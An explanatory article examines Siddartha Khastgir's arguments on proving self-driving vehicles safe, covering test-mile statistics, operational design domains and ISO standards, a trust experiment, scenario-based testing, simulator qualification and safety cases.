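# Siddartha Khastgir on proving the safety of autonomous and AI-based systems

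## Why Khastgir says test miles cannot prove a vehicle safe

Siddartha Khastgir is an automotive engineer who heads the Safe Autonomy research group at WMG (Warwick Manufacturing Group), part of the University of Warwick. The group studies how developers can show that self-driving vehicles are safe enough to use. Khastgir previously worked for Tata Motors and the engineering firm FEV. According to the University of Warwick's *Safe Autonomy* page, he now advises the UK's Department for Transport and represents the country at ISO, the international standards organisation, and at UNECE, a United Nations body that works on vehicle regulation. He led the writing of two ISO standards, ISO 22737 for low-speed automated vehicles such as shuttles and ISO 34503 for describing operating conditions. He was also technical author of BSI PAS 1883, the British counterpart to ISO 34503. He directs PAVE UK,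 a public-education body that WMG co-founded with government departments in 2024. Its first members were Wayve, Nissan and Uber, according to the University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026). His group has also done joint research with Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software. These industry ties are relevant because an argument against judging vehicles by mileage suits any company that has not yet driven far.

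An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within the conditions its developers designed it for. Those conditions, such as road type, weather and traffic, make up its operational design domain (ODD). A scenario describes how a driving situation unfolds over time, including the road, the weather and the other road users. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Khastgir wants developers to state the ODD, test the system on scenarios drawn from it and set out the results in a safety case. He reaches this position by rejecting a more obvious method, driving the car a very long way and counting the crashes.

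### The argument against counting miles

Khastgir made the case to a general audience in a TEDx talk, which the trade site Automotive IQ posted as Khastgir (2019), *How safe does a driverless car need to be?*, and again in an article for Zenzic, which coordinates the UK's self-driving testbeds. In the Zenzic article, he writes that studies suggest it would take more than 11 billion miles to prove self-driving vehicles safer than human drivers. The synopsis of a later version of the talk, BCS Coventry's *How safe does a driverless car need to be?* (2021), equates that distance to 20,000 trips to the moon and back.

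Khastgir also argues that miles differ in what they test. Billions of miles on deserted roads are of little use to a company that wants to operate in the middle of London or Tokyo, so he calls the number of miles "not a meaningful metric" for judging safety. The BCS synopsis adds that the whole distance would have to be driven again for each application, once for central London and once for rural Warwick. This is a separate objection, because even a mile full of incident can be of little use in assessing safety in a city where the incidents are of another kind.

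In the talk Khastgir offered "smart miles" as a replacement. Phillips (2019), in *We're all in this together*, describes these as miles that really challenge the technology, for instance in fog or in the light at sunset. The idea is sensible for finding faults, but it does not supply a new unit of safety, because nobody can add up smart miles without first deciding which conditions count and by how much. Testers who seek out fog also measure a crash rate for unusually foggy driving. To forecast the rate in ordinary use, they must know how often fog occurs there and reweight their results. The Zenzic article discusses types of scenario instead of miles.

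### Where the 11 billion miles comes from

The figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016).

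The simplest case assumes a car that never kills anyone during the test. Let r be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, n must be large enough that a car with a death rate of r would have at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), which is very nearly 3/r when r is small. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car's rate is lower would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

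The 2013 fatality rate is out of date. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the required test distance to about 224 million miles. It puts the rate since 2014 at between roughly 1.1 and 1.4, and any rate in that range requires more than 210 million miles.

The 11 billion answers a harder question. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, so 0.872 per 100 million miles against 1.09. How far must it drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower at all? Kalra and Paddock use the formula

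n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ the fleet's, and the two numbers on top correspond to the 95% and the 80%. The result is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. So it is the distance needed to detect one particular modest improvement in deaths. It is not a general price for proving a self-driving car safer than people.

The number of miles required depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. For a fleet only 5% better, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it could pass an exact version of the same test by driving about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, and it would pass about 87% of the time. Khastgir's "over 11 billion" leaves out the size of the improvement it assumes.

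The kind of harm matters as much, because injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths:

| Miles needed, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a lower rate, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

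A blog essay, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, argues that regulators need grounds to think a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, and that nobody needs proof that it is slightly better. Regulators treat teenagers with new licences in roughly this way, and they can get those grounds by releasing cars gradually and withdrawing them if incidents mount. Kalra and Paddock had already noted that a test of "non-inferiority", meaning no more than some small amount worse than human drivers, could need fewer miles. The reduction is limited for deaths, though, because even a test with no deaths, which would show only parity, takes hundreds of millions of miles.

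### What Waymo's record changes

Khastgir makes two claims. The weaker one is that miles alone are not enough. Kalra and Paddock agree, and they recommend simulation and scenario testing alongside road driving, citing an early paper of Khastgir's as an example. The stronger one is that miles are not a meaningful metric, which Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic does not imply. The distinction had little practical importance in 2016, when nobody had driven enough miles, but one company now has.

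Waymo, the US robotaxi operator that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 against 58. The reduction in injury crashes was similar, at 80%, in an earlier published comparison at 7.1 million miles that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites.

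Those are the company's own analyses, but an outside study reached a similar result. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than people did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results by city are rougher, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

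For common crashes, the strong claim is wrong as stated. Crashes per mile are the most direct evidence of how Waymo's cars perform on the road, and the cars have driven enough miles to measure the rate. But Khastgir has a point that interpreting those miles depends on where they were driven. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, a more than threefold difference, so a total that ignores location would mean very little. Waymo's analysts restrict the human figures to the same counties and to surface streets, then reweight them by where the cars drive within each county. They advise against comparing with a national average.

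The same data somewhat weaken his premise about place. Waymo's injury-crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, even though the human rates vary widely. Its performance seems to have carried over from one city to the next. However, none of the cities has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so this is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in Oslo.

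Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it reports only together with serious injuries. Its total is close to the 275 million miles of RAND's simplest case, but that case requires zero deaths, one unchanging system and a human benchmark that matches the roads in question, whereas Waymo pools many software versions. Waymo had three serious crashes where 58 were expected, which makes a lower death rate likely but is not a direct measurement of it. Because it lacks the miles, the company uses scenario-based testing in simulation for more direct evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

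Timing is also a problem. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, pointed out on an engineers' mailing list that asking whether a vehicle should be allowed into mass operation is different from asking whether one already in mass operation has turned out safe (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Aviation regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents, but they find it hard to tell, at certification, whether a new type will be one of the exceptions. Waymo's 271 million miles came after somebody had decided to take the driver out. The company treats them as a check after deployment and uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready.

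London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026), the notice for a hearing at which Khastgir was a guest, lists too few test miles among the reasons sceptics give for doubting the safety benefits of robotaxis. The sceptics conclude that nobody knows whether robotaxis improve safety, whereas Khastgir concludes that developers need other evidence.

### Driving as an addition to earlier confidence

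Strigini and colleagues at City and at Heriot-Watt University think RAND's set-up leaves out important evidence that developers have before they put a car on the road. This evidence comes from design reviews, simulations and often a simple back-up system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask how much driving adds to the confidence this evidence already provides.

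Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for very little. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, which in their example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. How the remaining belief is spread over other possible rates stays open, and the method picks whichever spread is least favourable to the car. When no deaths occur, the least favourable spread puts θ exactly at the goal and everything else just above the human rate. Every mile without a death then shifts the odds slightly towards the good car, and after n miles the odds are very nearly

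θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

with p the human death rate per mile and ε the goal. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who begins at θ = 0.9, or 9 to 1, needs 69 million miles without a death. One who begins at θ = 0.1 needs 476 million. RAND's 275 million lies between the two.

This makes mileage useful, but only as supporting evidence. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Before any road test, the assessor must already be 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a person, and Zhao and colleagues write that how to justify such strong beliefs is an unsolved problem. If one death occurs during testing, the mileage required by their theorem rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, with the same prior and the same target.

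In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) imagine a car that has driven those 69 million miles in City A and is about to move to City B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, B needs no testing. At 99% certainty, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor has no separate engineering evidence about B. The same calculation applies to a new software version. So Khastgir's claim that each place requires the whole distance again overstates the testing needed when the assessor can show that two places are alike, and if anything understates it when the assessor is only fairly sure.

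Later work tries to justify both steps better. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages and uses the safe driving in each stage to support a slightly bolder prediction for the next. This gives the blog essay's gradual release a mathematical basis. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses the move from A to B. In its example, the road network stays the same while the season changes from autumn and winter to spring and summer. The assessor can base their certainty that the new conditions are no worse on a comparison of how often safety-relevant scenarios occur in each. To use miles from one setting as evidence in another, an assessor therefore needs descriptions of both sets of conditions that are detailed enough to compare.

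## Stating and monitoring the conditions in which a system is safe

Khastgir thinks developers should describe the conditions in which a vehicle is safe. In his Zenzic article, he defines "absolute safety" as zero possibility of injury from any cause, and calls it a myth because a vehicle may meet an unbounded number of scenarios in its lifetime. He considers it more realistic to expect manufacturers to define accurately what their vehicles can and cannot handle, starting with the ODD.

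Limiting the claim to an ODD makes it testable. "This car is safe" does not specify which conditions to test. If the claim is that the car drives safely on dry motorways, a failure on a dry motorway counts against it, while poor driving in snow does not, provided the car never drives itself in snow. Although an ODD restricts the kinds of scenario, testing still cannot cover them all, because traffic even on a dry motorway can move in an unlimited number of ways. A developer can also make the claim easier to defend by shrinking the ODD until the car is of little use. To reveal this, somebody must also describe the place where the car will be used.

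### The design domain and the place of use

SAE International, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, wrote the formal definition of the ODD, which also allows limits on place and time of day. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) defines the target operational domain (TOD) as the "set of operating conditions in which an ADS will be expected to operate". Every system that works in a given place faces the same TOD, but each has its own ODD, which can change when engineers replace a sensor. ISO also defines a current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

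ISO's account of how the ODD and TOD relate is slightly muddled. ISO says that the TOD is often the larger set, then two paragraphs later that the ODD can generally be expected to be larger. Either can be larger. If a city treats its TOD as a requirement, it will admit only systems whose ODD covers all of it. If a company puts a dry-weather system on a British motorway, the TOD will include rain that the ODD does not. The two can also overlap only in part, since the same system may cope with desert heat that never occurs on the motorway. The conditions that need extra safety measures are those inside the TOD but outside the ODD.

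### How developers write an ODD

One reason Khastgir gives for a common format is that manufacturers were describing their ODDs in widely differing ways. The first such format was BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known as PAS 1883, and ISO 34503 built on it. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) replaced the 2020 version, keeping the number PAS 1883 and adding attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

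ISO 34503 sorts conditions into a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, lighting and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. For each attribute, the writer can include a condition, exclude it or allow it conditionally. A developer might include motorways, exclude snowfall and allow night driving only where there are street lights.

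The writer must also choose a default. In a permissive description, anything unmentioned is inside the ODD, and in a restrictive one it is outside. ASAM, a German-based association that sets data formats for the car industry, allows both in its concept paper for the OpenODD standard. The paper also repeats a comment from PAS 1883 that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so the default matters. An author who writes permissively and forgets about smoke has claimed that the car can drive through it. The restrictive default is safer, but it helps only with conditions that somebody has listed.

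ISO 34503 uses structured natural language for human readers. OpenODD, which ASAM (2025) released in version 1.0.0, puts the same kind of statement into machine-readable formats, such as YAML files and spreadsheets. It also covers TODs and current conditions, so software can compare a vehicle's ODD with the conditions in a particular place. In an example from the University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*, a city publishes a description of its downtown area, and manufacturers check their vehicles against it. In another example, from the concept paper, a road operator warns a car before it takes a route that would exceed its ODD. Khastgir led the concept project, and ASAM lists him as the person who proposed the standard.

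ISO 22737, the standard for low-speed vehicles, sets performance requirements and gives guidance on the ODD. It applies to Level 4 vehicles, which need no human ready to take over within their ODD. According to the University of Warwick's *First International safety standard for fully automated driving systems has been published*, the 2021 standard covers obstacle detection, emergency stops and test procedures for shuttles on predefined routes. The ODD is easier to use on a fixed route because an operator can check every street before service begins.

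### What happens when it starts to rain

Khastgir illustrates an ODD with a system that works only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. To monitor such limits, engineers have to turn them into statements that are true or false at a given time and place. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a notation for this. Each statement compares one attribute with a value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h", and the car is inside its ODD only while every statement is true.

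For the motorway system, defining "dry" takes at least two statements, because ISO 34503 classifies rainfall under weather and the state of the road under scenery. The data sources below are possibilities, since which ones to use depends on the vehicle.

| Statement | Possible source of data | When rain begins |
|---|---|---|
| Road = divided motorway with four lanes | Map and satellite position | Stays true |
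| Rainfall = none | Windscreen sensor, weather service | Becomes false at once |
| Road surface = dry | Camera, or an estimate from recent rainfall | Becomes false soon after, and stays false when the rain stops |

A car that monitored only rainfall would start driving itself again on a wet road as soon as the shower ended. The rainfall statement is also hard to write. If the limit is zero, the car stops driving itself at the first drop. If it is a number of millimetres per hour, engineers must decide over what period and area to measure, because an hourly average will miss a cloudburst that began a minute ago. The scope of the revised British guide, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time.

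Once any statement is false, the system has left its ODD and must act. A Level 3 system, which relies on a driver who can take over when asked, can issue a "transition demand". A system with no such driver must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Both take time. At 110 km/h a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds, and if it has left its ODD because of rain, it travels that distance in conditions where its developers have not claimed that it drives safely. The developers therefore have to set the stated limit some way short of the system's real one, or have the car detect the rain before reaching it. ISO wants tests outside the ODD as well as inside it, and says the tests outside it matter for preventing misuse.

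### Measuring every condition

ISO 34503 leaves the requirements for monitoring out of its scope. Khastgir took up the subject in a 2022 conference talk. In the abstract, *Introducing Distributed ODD Awareness*, he argues that defining an ODD implicitly requires the system to monitor every attribute in it, which he thinks can be impractical with on-board sensors alone. His proposed framework adds roadside sensors and outside databases, which send their measurements to the car. On a motorway, for example, a weather station two kilometres ahead could report a shower early enough for the driver to take over before the car reaches it.

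The abstract describes a framework but reports no trial of it. The idea also makes the car dependent on its data connection, which ISO 34503 lists as an ODD attribute, so developers would need a rule for what the car does when the signal drops. Khastgir writes elsewhere that the measurability of ODD attributes needs more research from several disciplines. Britain's weather service (the Met Office) and its national measurement laboratory (NPL) helped write OpenODD.

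### Informed safety and the trust experiment

Khastgir separates making a product safe from making sure that people use it safely. He coined the term "informed safety" for the latter, meaning that users know a system's limits and keep its use within them. The introduction to ISO 34503 also uses the term, but this is little independent support because he led the writing of the standard. The evidence comes from a driving-simulator experiment in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018).

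Of the 56 licensed drivers recruited, 48 finished. Each sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car, holding an emergency stop button, and rode around the Warwick campus twice for about ten minutes. Each complete run contained five hazards, including a pedestrian who suddenly stepped in front of the car and traffic lights that the car could not detect in fog or rain. The car could handle one of the five hazards for 21 participants and four for another 12. Participants gained points for time in automated mode and for necessary stops. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run.

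Before the second run, a researcher read these two groups a script on what the car could not do and why. The researcher explained, for example, that a cheap camera works poorly in fog and that the software might fail to determine who has priority at a roundabout. Participants then rated their trust in the system (that it does what its makers say) and their trust with the system (that they could work around its limits).

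| Average before and after the explanation | Car handles 1 hazard in 5 | Car handles 4 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% → 65.4% | 54.2% → 70.5% |
| Trust with the system | 49.2% → 64.9% | 53.7% → 59.7% |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.47 → 2.67 | 1.73 → 1.36 |
| Crashes per person | 1.00 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.42 |

The rise in trust in the system was statistically significant, but the rise in trust with the system was not (p = 0.065). With the weaker car, all 21 participants crashed on the first run and 8 crashed on the second. With the better car, the changes in stops and crashes were not significant. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that telling people about a system's limits helps them adjust their trust to a suitable level.

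The trust ratings do not fit that conclusion well. After the explanation, people trusted the two cars about equally, although one could handle four times as many hazards as the other. This is reasonable if trust means only that a car does what its makers say, since a participant who knows that the camera is poor can expect it to fail in fog. But then a manufacturer cannot tell from a high rating whether people will rely on the car too much.

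The fall in crashes is more useful evidence, but practice may explain part of it, because participants always received the explanation before their second run. A control group of 15 rode twice with no explanation, and their trust did not change significantly. However, they switched between the better and the weaker car, and the paper does not report their crashes. Even the jump in unnecessary stops is hard to interpret, because every first run in the weaker car ended early in a crash, so participants had less time to press the button wrongly.

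### Passengers without controls

Everyone in the experiment could stop the car, and Khastgir's definition in the Zenzic article likewise refers to drivers who can keep a vehicle within its limits. A passenger in a robotaxi has little use for knowledge of its ODD, beyond declining the ride if it looks like rain and perhaps asking the car to pull over. A stop button would help less than it might seem to, since Khastgir and colleagues found that most of the crashes happened because people pressed too late, even though they knew their job was to watch for trouble.

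In a driverless service, the operator decides where and when the cars run and the authorities decide whether to admit them, so they can act on the system's limits. ISO 34503 already lists insurers and governments among its end users. Informed safety makes sense as a duty on these organisations, but an experiment on individuals with a brake button is not evidence that organisations will carry out that duty well. The experiment is more relevant to private cars whose drivers choose when to switch the system on. For these cars, Khastgir and colleagues concede that people do not read manuals. They suggest virtual tours at the dealership and live information from the car, but tested neither.

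### Conditions that people do not think to list

In a short position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Philippa Ryan and John McDermid of the University of York question whether a list of conditions in human terms can describe the limits of a learned system. People divide driving conditions into categories such as rain, fog and junctions, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may be sensitive to differences that nobody would think to name. Ryan and McDermid show an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that a more detailed ODD would at best cover a few more cases, and might give the people who write it false confidence.

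Suppose the motorway car passes a lorry with a street scene painted on its side. The road is dry and divided, every condition in the ODD holds, and nothing triggers the monitor, yet the car may brake for a painted pedestrian. The objection does little to weaken the ODD as a statement of where the developer claims the car is safe, because an accident there would still count against the claim. It is a much bigger problem for runtime monitoring, since a check on the listed conditions cannot catch a failure that happens while all of them hold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) supports this point, noting that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating domain well, and that the limits they set for a whole system do not always match those that matter to its learned parts.

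Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained network to find out where it works, then use the gaps to design better monitors and safeguards, though they say they do not know how feasible this is. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* offers a partial method, tested in an autonomous driving case study, in which a monitor learns to predict from a series of observations that the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. A learned boundary may follow the system's real limits more closely than a written one, but it could be much harder to explain to a driver or a city council, and informed safety depends on that explanation. Developers who use such a monitor would still need a written ODD, and evidence that the monitor catches failures the written ODD misses.

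## From test scenarios to a safety case

An ODD lists conditions, but a tester also has to decide what happens in them. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, a 2023 report that grew out of workshops with regulators and developers, describes seven steps from the ODD to a safety argument. Developers create scenarios that fit the ODD, format them in a shared way and store them in a library. They plan which ones to run in simulation, on a track or on the road, and execute them. Then they analyse each run against a definition of safe behaviour and decide whether the whole set covers the ODD well enough. The ODD affects every step. If it includes rain, for example, the library must include scenarios with rain, and the simulator has to reproduce how rain affects a camera.

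WMG calls this work performance assurance and concedes that it cannot be enough, because nobody could run every possible scenario before approval, even in simulation. It therefore adds process assurance, an audit of how the company defines its ODD, sets requirements, accepts risks and monitors its vehicles after release. It also adds usage assurance, which checks that the people at the company and the regulator who carry out those processes have the skills to do so. These audits give some reason to expect that the car will respond safely if a pedestrian steps out in a way that nobody tested, but that confidence is hard to quantify. WMG also notes that no benchmark credentials exist for the auditors.

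### One pedestrian at four levels of detail

Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer defined three of them in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). Neurohr and colleagues later added the abstract level, according to the survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023). The values in this example are illustrative.

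| Level | Form | A pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of the vehicle |
| Abstract | The same relations in a form software can read | Pedestrian behind parked car, then pedestrian in vehicle's lane and ahead of it |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Vehicle at 20–50 km/h, gap of 5–60 m, walking speed of 0.5–3 m/s, road dry or wet |
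| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 40 km/h, 20 m, 1.5 m/s, dry |

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains that the ODD supplies many of the ranges. For example, a vehicle whose ODD stops at 50 km/h does not need to be tested at 80 km/h.

In the concrete case, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 14 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 21 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 10 km/h. So a single logical scenario contains both passes and failures, and ten values for each of six parameters make a million concrete scenarios.

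Some of those scenarios are impossible to pass by braking. At 50 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, the same car has barely begun to slow when it reaches the pedestrian. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition of safe behaviour, which WMG wants to base on codes such as Britain's Highway Code. If the definition requires a car to slow down beside parked vehicles, the car failed several seconds before the pedestrian appeared.

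### Where the scenarios come from

Khastgir favours what he calls hazard-based testing, which looks for how a system fails instead of confirming that it works. WMG's report lists eight sources of scenarios and sorts them into two groups. One group, data-based methods, starts from accident databases, insurance claims and recordings of real driving. Accident records might show, for instance, that many injured pedestrians came out from behind a bus.

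Knowledge-based methods start from an analysis of the system and its setting. In one such method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), engineers ask how each command could cause harm if it came late, early or not at all. They might trace a late braking command to a tracker that loses track of a pedestrian who passes behind a van, and then write a scenario to test for that fault. Testers can also combine the road types, weather and road users in the ODD into situations that no accident record contains. Algorithms then choose the parameter values most likely to expose a failure.

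WMG and Deepen AI keep the results in the Safety Pool Scenario Database, which they opened to the public in September 2022. Khastgir told James (2023), in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*, that it held more than 250,000 scenarios, covering cities, motorways, rural roads and various weather conditions. More than 500 organisations had enrolled. Users can search by ODD, and they earn access to the restricted part by contributing their own scenarios, which WMG scores for quality and quantity. They cannot buy this access. Regulators can read the scenarios in structured English, and developers can load a machine-readable version into a simulator.

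Khastgir told James that there will be no "golden set" of scenarios for all systems, because each system has its own ODD and design. The French transport ministry's guidance, DGITM (2025), describes plans for about ten "essential" scenarios that every system must face. The two positions are compatible if the ten are a minimum. Khastgir also said that the biggest challenge was ensuring that a database has a complete and representative set of scenarios for a given ODD. A count of 250,000 doesn't show that a set is complete or representative, since it could include thousands of variations on a lane change and very few scenarios in which a child runs after a ball.

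### Testing the simulator

Most of these scenarios must run in simulation. If a simulated camera sees pedestrians more clearly than a real one does, a dangerous car can pass. WMG proposes a check in which engineers record the raw sensor output of a real car as it drives a route. They then drive a virtual copy of the car along the same route in the simulator and compare the two outputs, both for fixed objects such as kerbs and for moving ones such as pedestrians. The driving software responds only to what the sensors give it, so this tests the modelled world and the modelled sensors together. Auditors also examine how the developers built the simulator and whether its users are competent. The simulator qualifies only if it passes all three checks, and even then its results deserve less confidence outside a "sweet spot".

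ISO (2026) published this scheme on 7 October as ISO/PAS 34506. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard requires. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* confirms that this is the simulation standard WMG announced in November. Khastgir led the project with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, which funded the underlying research.

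The document covers open-loop tests, in which the car's decisions do not change what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. The pedestrian scenario needs a closed loop because braking changes the outcome. The scope is narrower than the headlines suggest, as it excludes the validation of individual sensor or vehicle models and the evaluation of the driving system. People can still use a qualified simulator to run a set of tests that is far too easy. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the document, told Highways News he hopes it will develop to cover the latest advances in simulation.

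### From results to an argument

WMG divides the safety case into two parts. The system safety case is the argument that the vehicle is safe within its ODD, and it holds until somebody modifies the system. The operational safety case is the argument that the vehicle is safe in a particular place, so the developer needs a new one for each deployment. In the pedestrian example, the developer might claim in the system case that the car, driving at any speed up to 50 km/h, avoids people who step out, and support this with simulated runs, a smaller number of track tests and proof that the simulator is qualified. In the operational case for London, the developer would have to add that Londoners do not step out in ways that those tests omitted.

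This arrangement addresses Khastgir's objection that miles driven in one place are poor evidence of safety in another, because a developer can reuse the system case and redo only the local part. But both cases depend on the "decide" step, where WMG relies on coverage criteria, which are rules about how much of the ODD the tests must reach.

### What coverage leaves unknown

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Strigini and two colleagues argue that coverage cannot support a claim about risk. A developer can run a test in every cell of a grid of speeds and distances and still not know how often the car will crash. The size of the cells is also somewhat arbitrary. The five researchers ask when testers should stop, how much risk remains at that point, whether scenario-based testing finds the faults that matter most in use,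 and how the simulator's fidelity affects the answers. The criticism comes partly from inside WMG, where Zhao and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou work.

They propose to measure the probability of failure per scenario, for a scenario drawn at random from real operation. If θᵢ is the chance of failure in logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is the share of operation that the scenario makes up, then

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

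Suppose a car fails in 1% of scenarios where a pedestrian steps out and in 0.01% of all others, and that pedestrians step out in 2% of the scenarios it encounters. It would fail in about 3 of every 10,000 scenarios overall. A tester who ran equal numbers of both kinds would see about 50 failures in 10,000. The tests are sound, but nobody can convert their results into a risk without knowing how often each kind of scenario occurs.

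RAND's arithmetic also applies to scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one random scenario in a million, testers must run about three million random scenarios without a failure. They need just as many in simulation, although each one costs less to run.

To compare how well the two methods find faults, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing. The model assumes the car has one fault, which causes failure in a share q of random scenarios. Engineers remove the fault completely if testing exposes it; otherwise it stays. The model treats miles as random scenarios, and after t of them the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. For scenario-based testing, d is the chance that one test exposes the fault.

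If the fault is spread evenly over all logical scenarios, the expected rate becomes q(1 − d)ᵗ, so scenario-based testing is better only when d is greater than q. Choosing difficult tests therefore helps only if their difficulty makes the fault more likely to appear.

In the other case, the fault is confined to one of n logical scenarios, and the tests are divided equally among them. The expected rate is then q(1 − d)^(t/n). The result depends on whether that logical scenario makes up more or less than 1/n of real operation. The figures below are for 1,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, with a fault that appears in 10% of cases within its scenario.

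| Failures per million random scenarios | Fault's scenario is 0.1% of operation | Fault's scenario is 5% of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected after 1,000 random scenarios | 90 | 33 |
| Expected after 10 tests in each logical scenario | 35 | 1,740 |

Scenario-based testing is better for the rare situation. For the common one, it uses 990 of its 1,000 tests elsewhere and leaves about fifty times as much risk as random driving does. (The paper's last sentence on this example calls scenario-based testing the better method, but this is a slip, because the inequality shows the opposite.) Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They also cite an old study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs". Each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, so a team can fix many such faults and barely change the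 risk.

### How closely a simulator must match the road

Zhao and colleagues define "risk estimation fidelity", which requires the failure rates estimated in simulation and on the road to agree within a set tolerance at a set confidence level. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The target is agreement within two percentage points at 95% confidence, but these results give only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises that to 91%. The simulator meets the target only after engineers improve it, when it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

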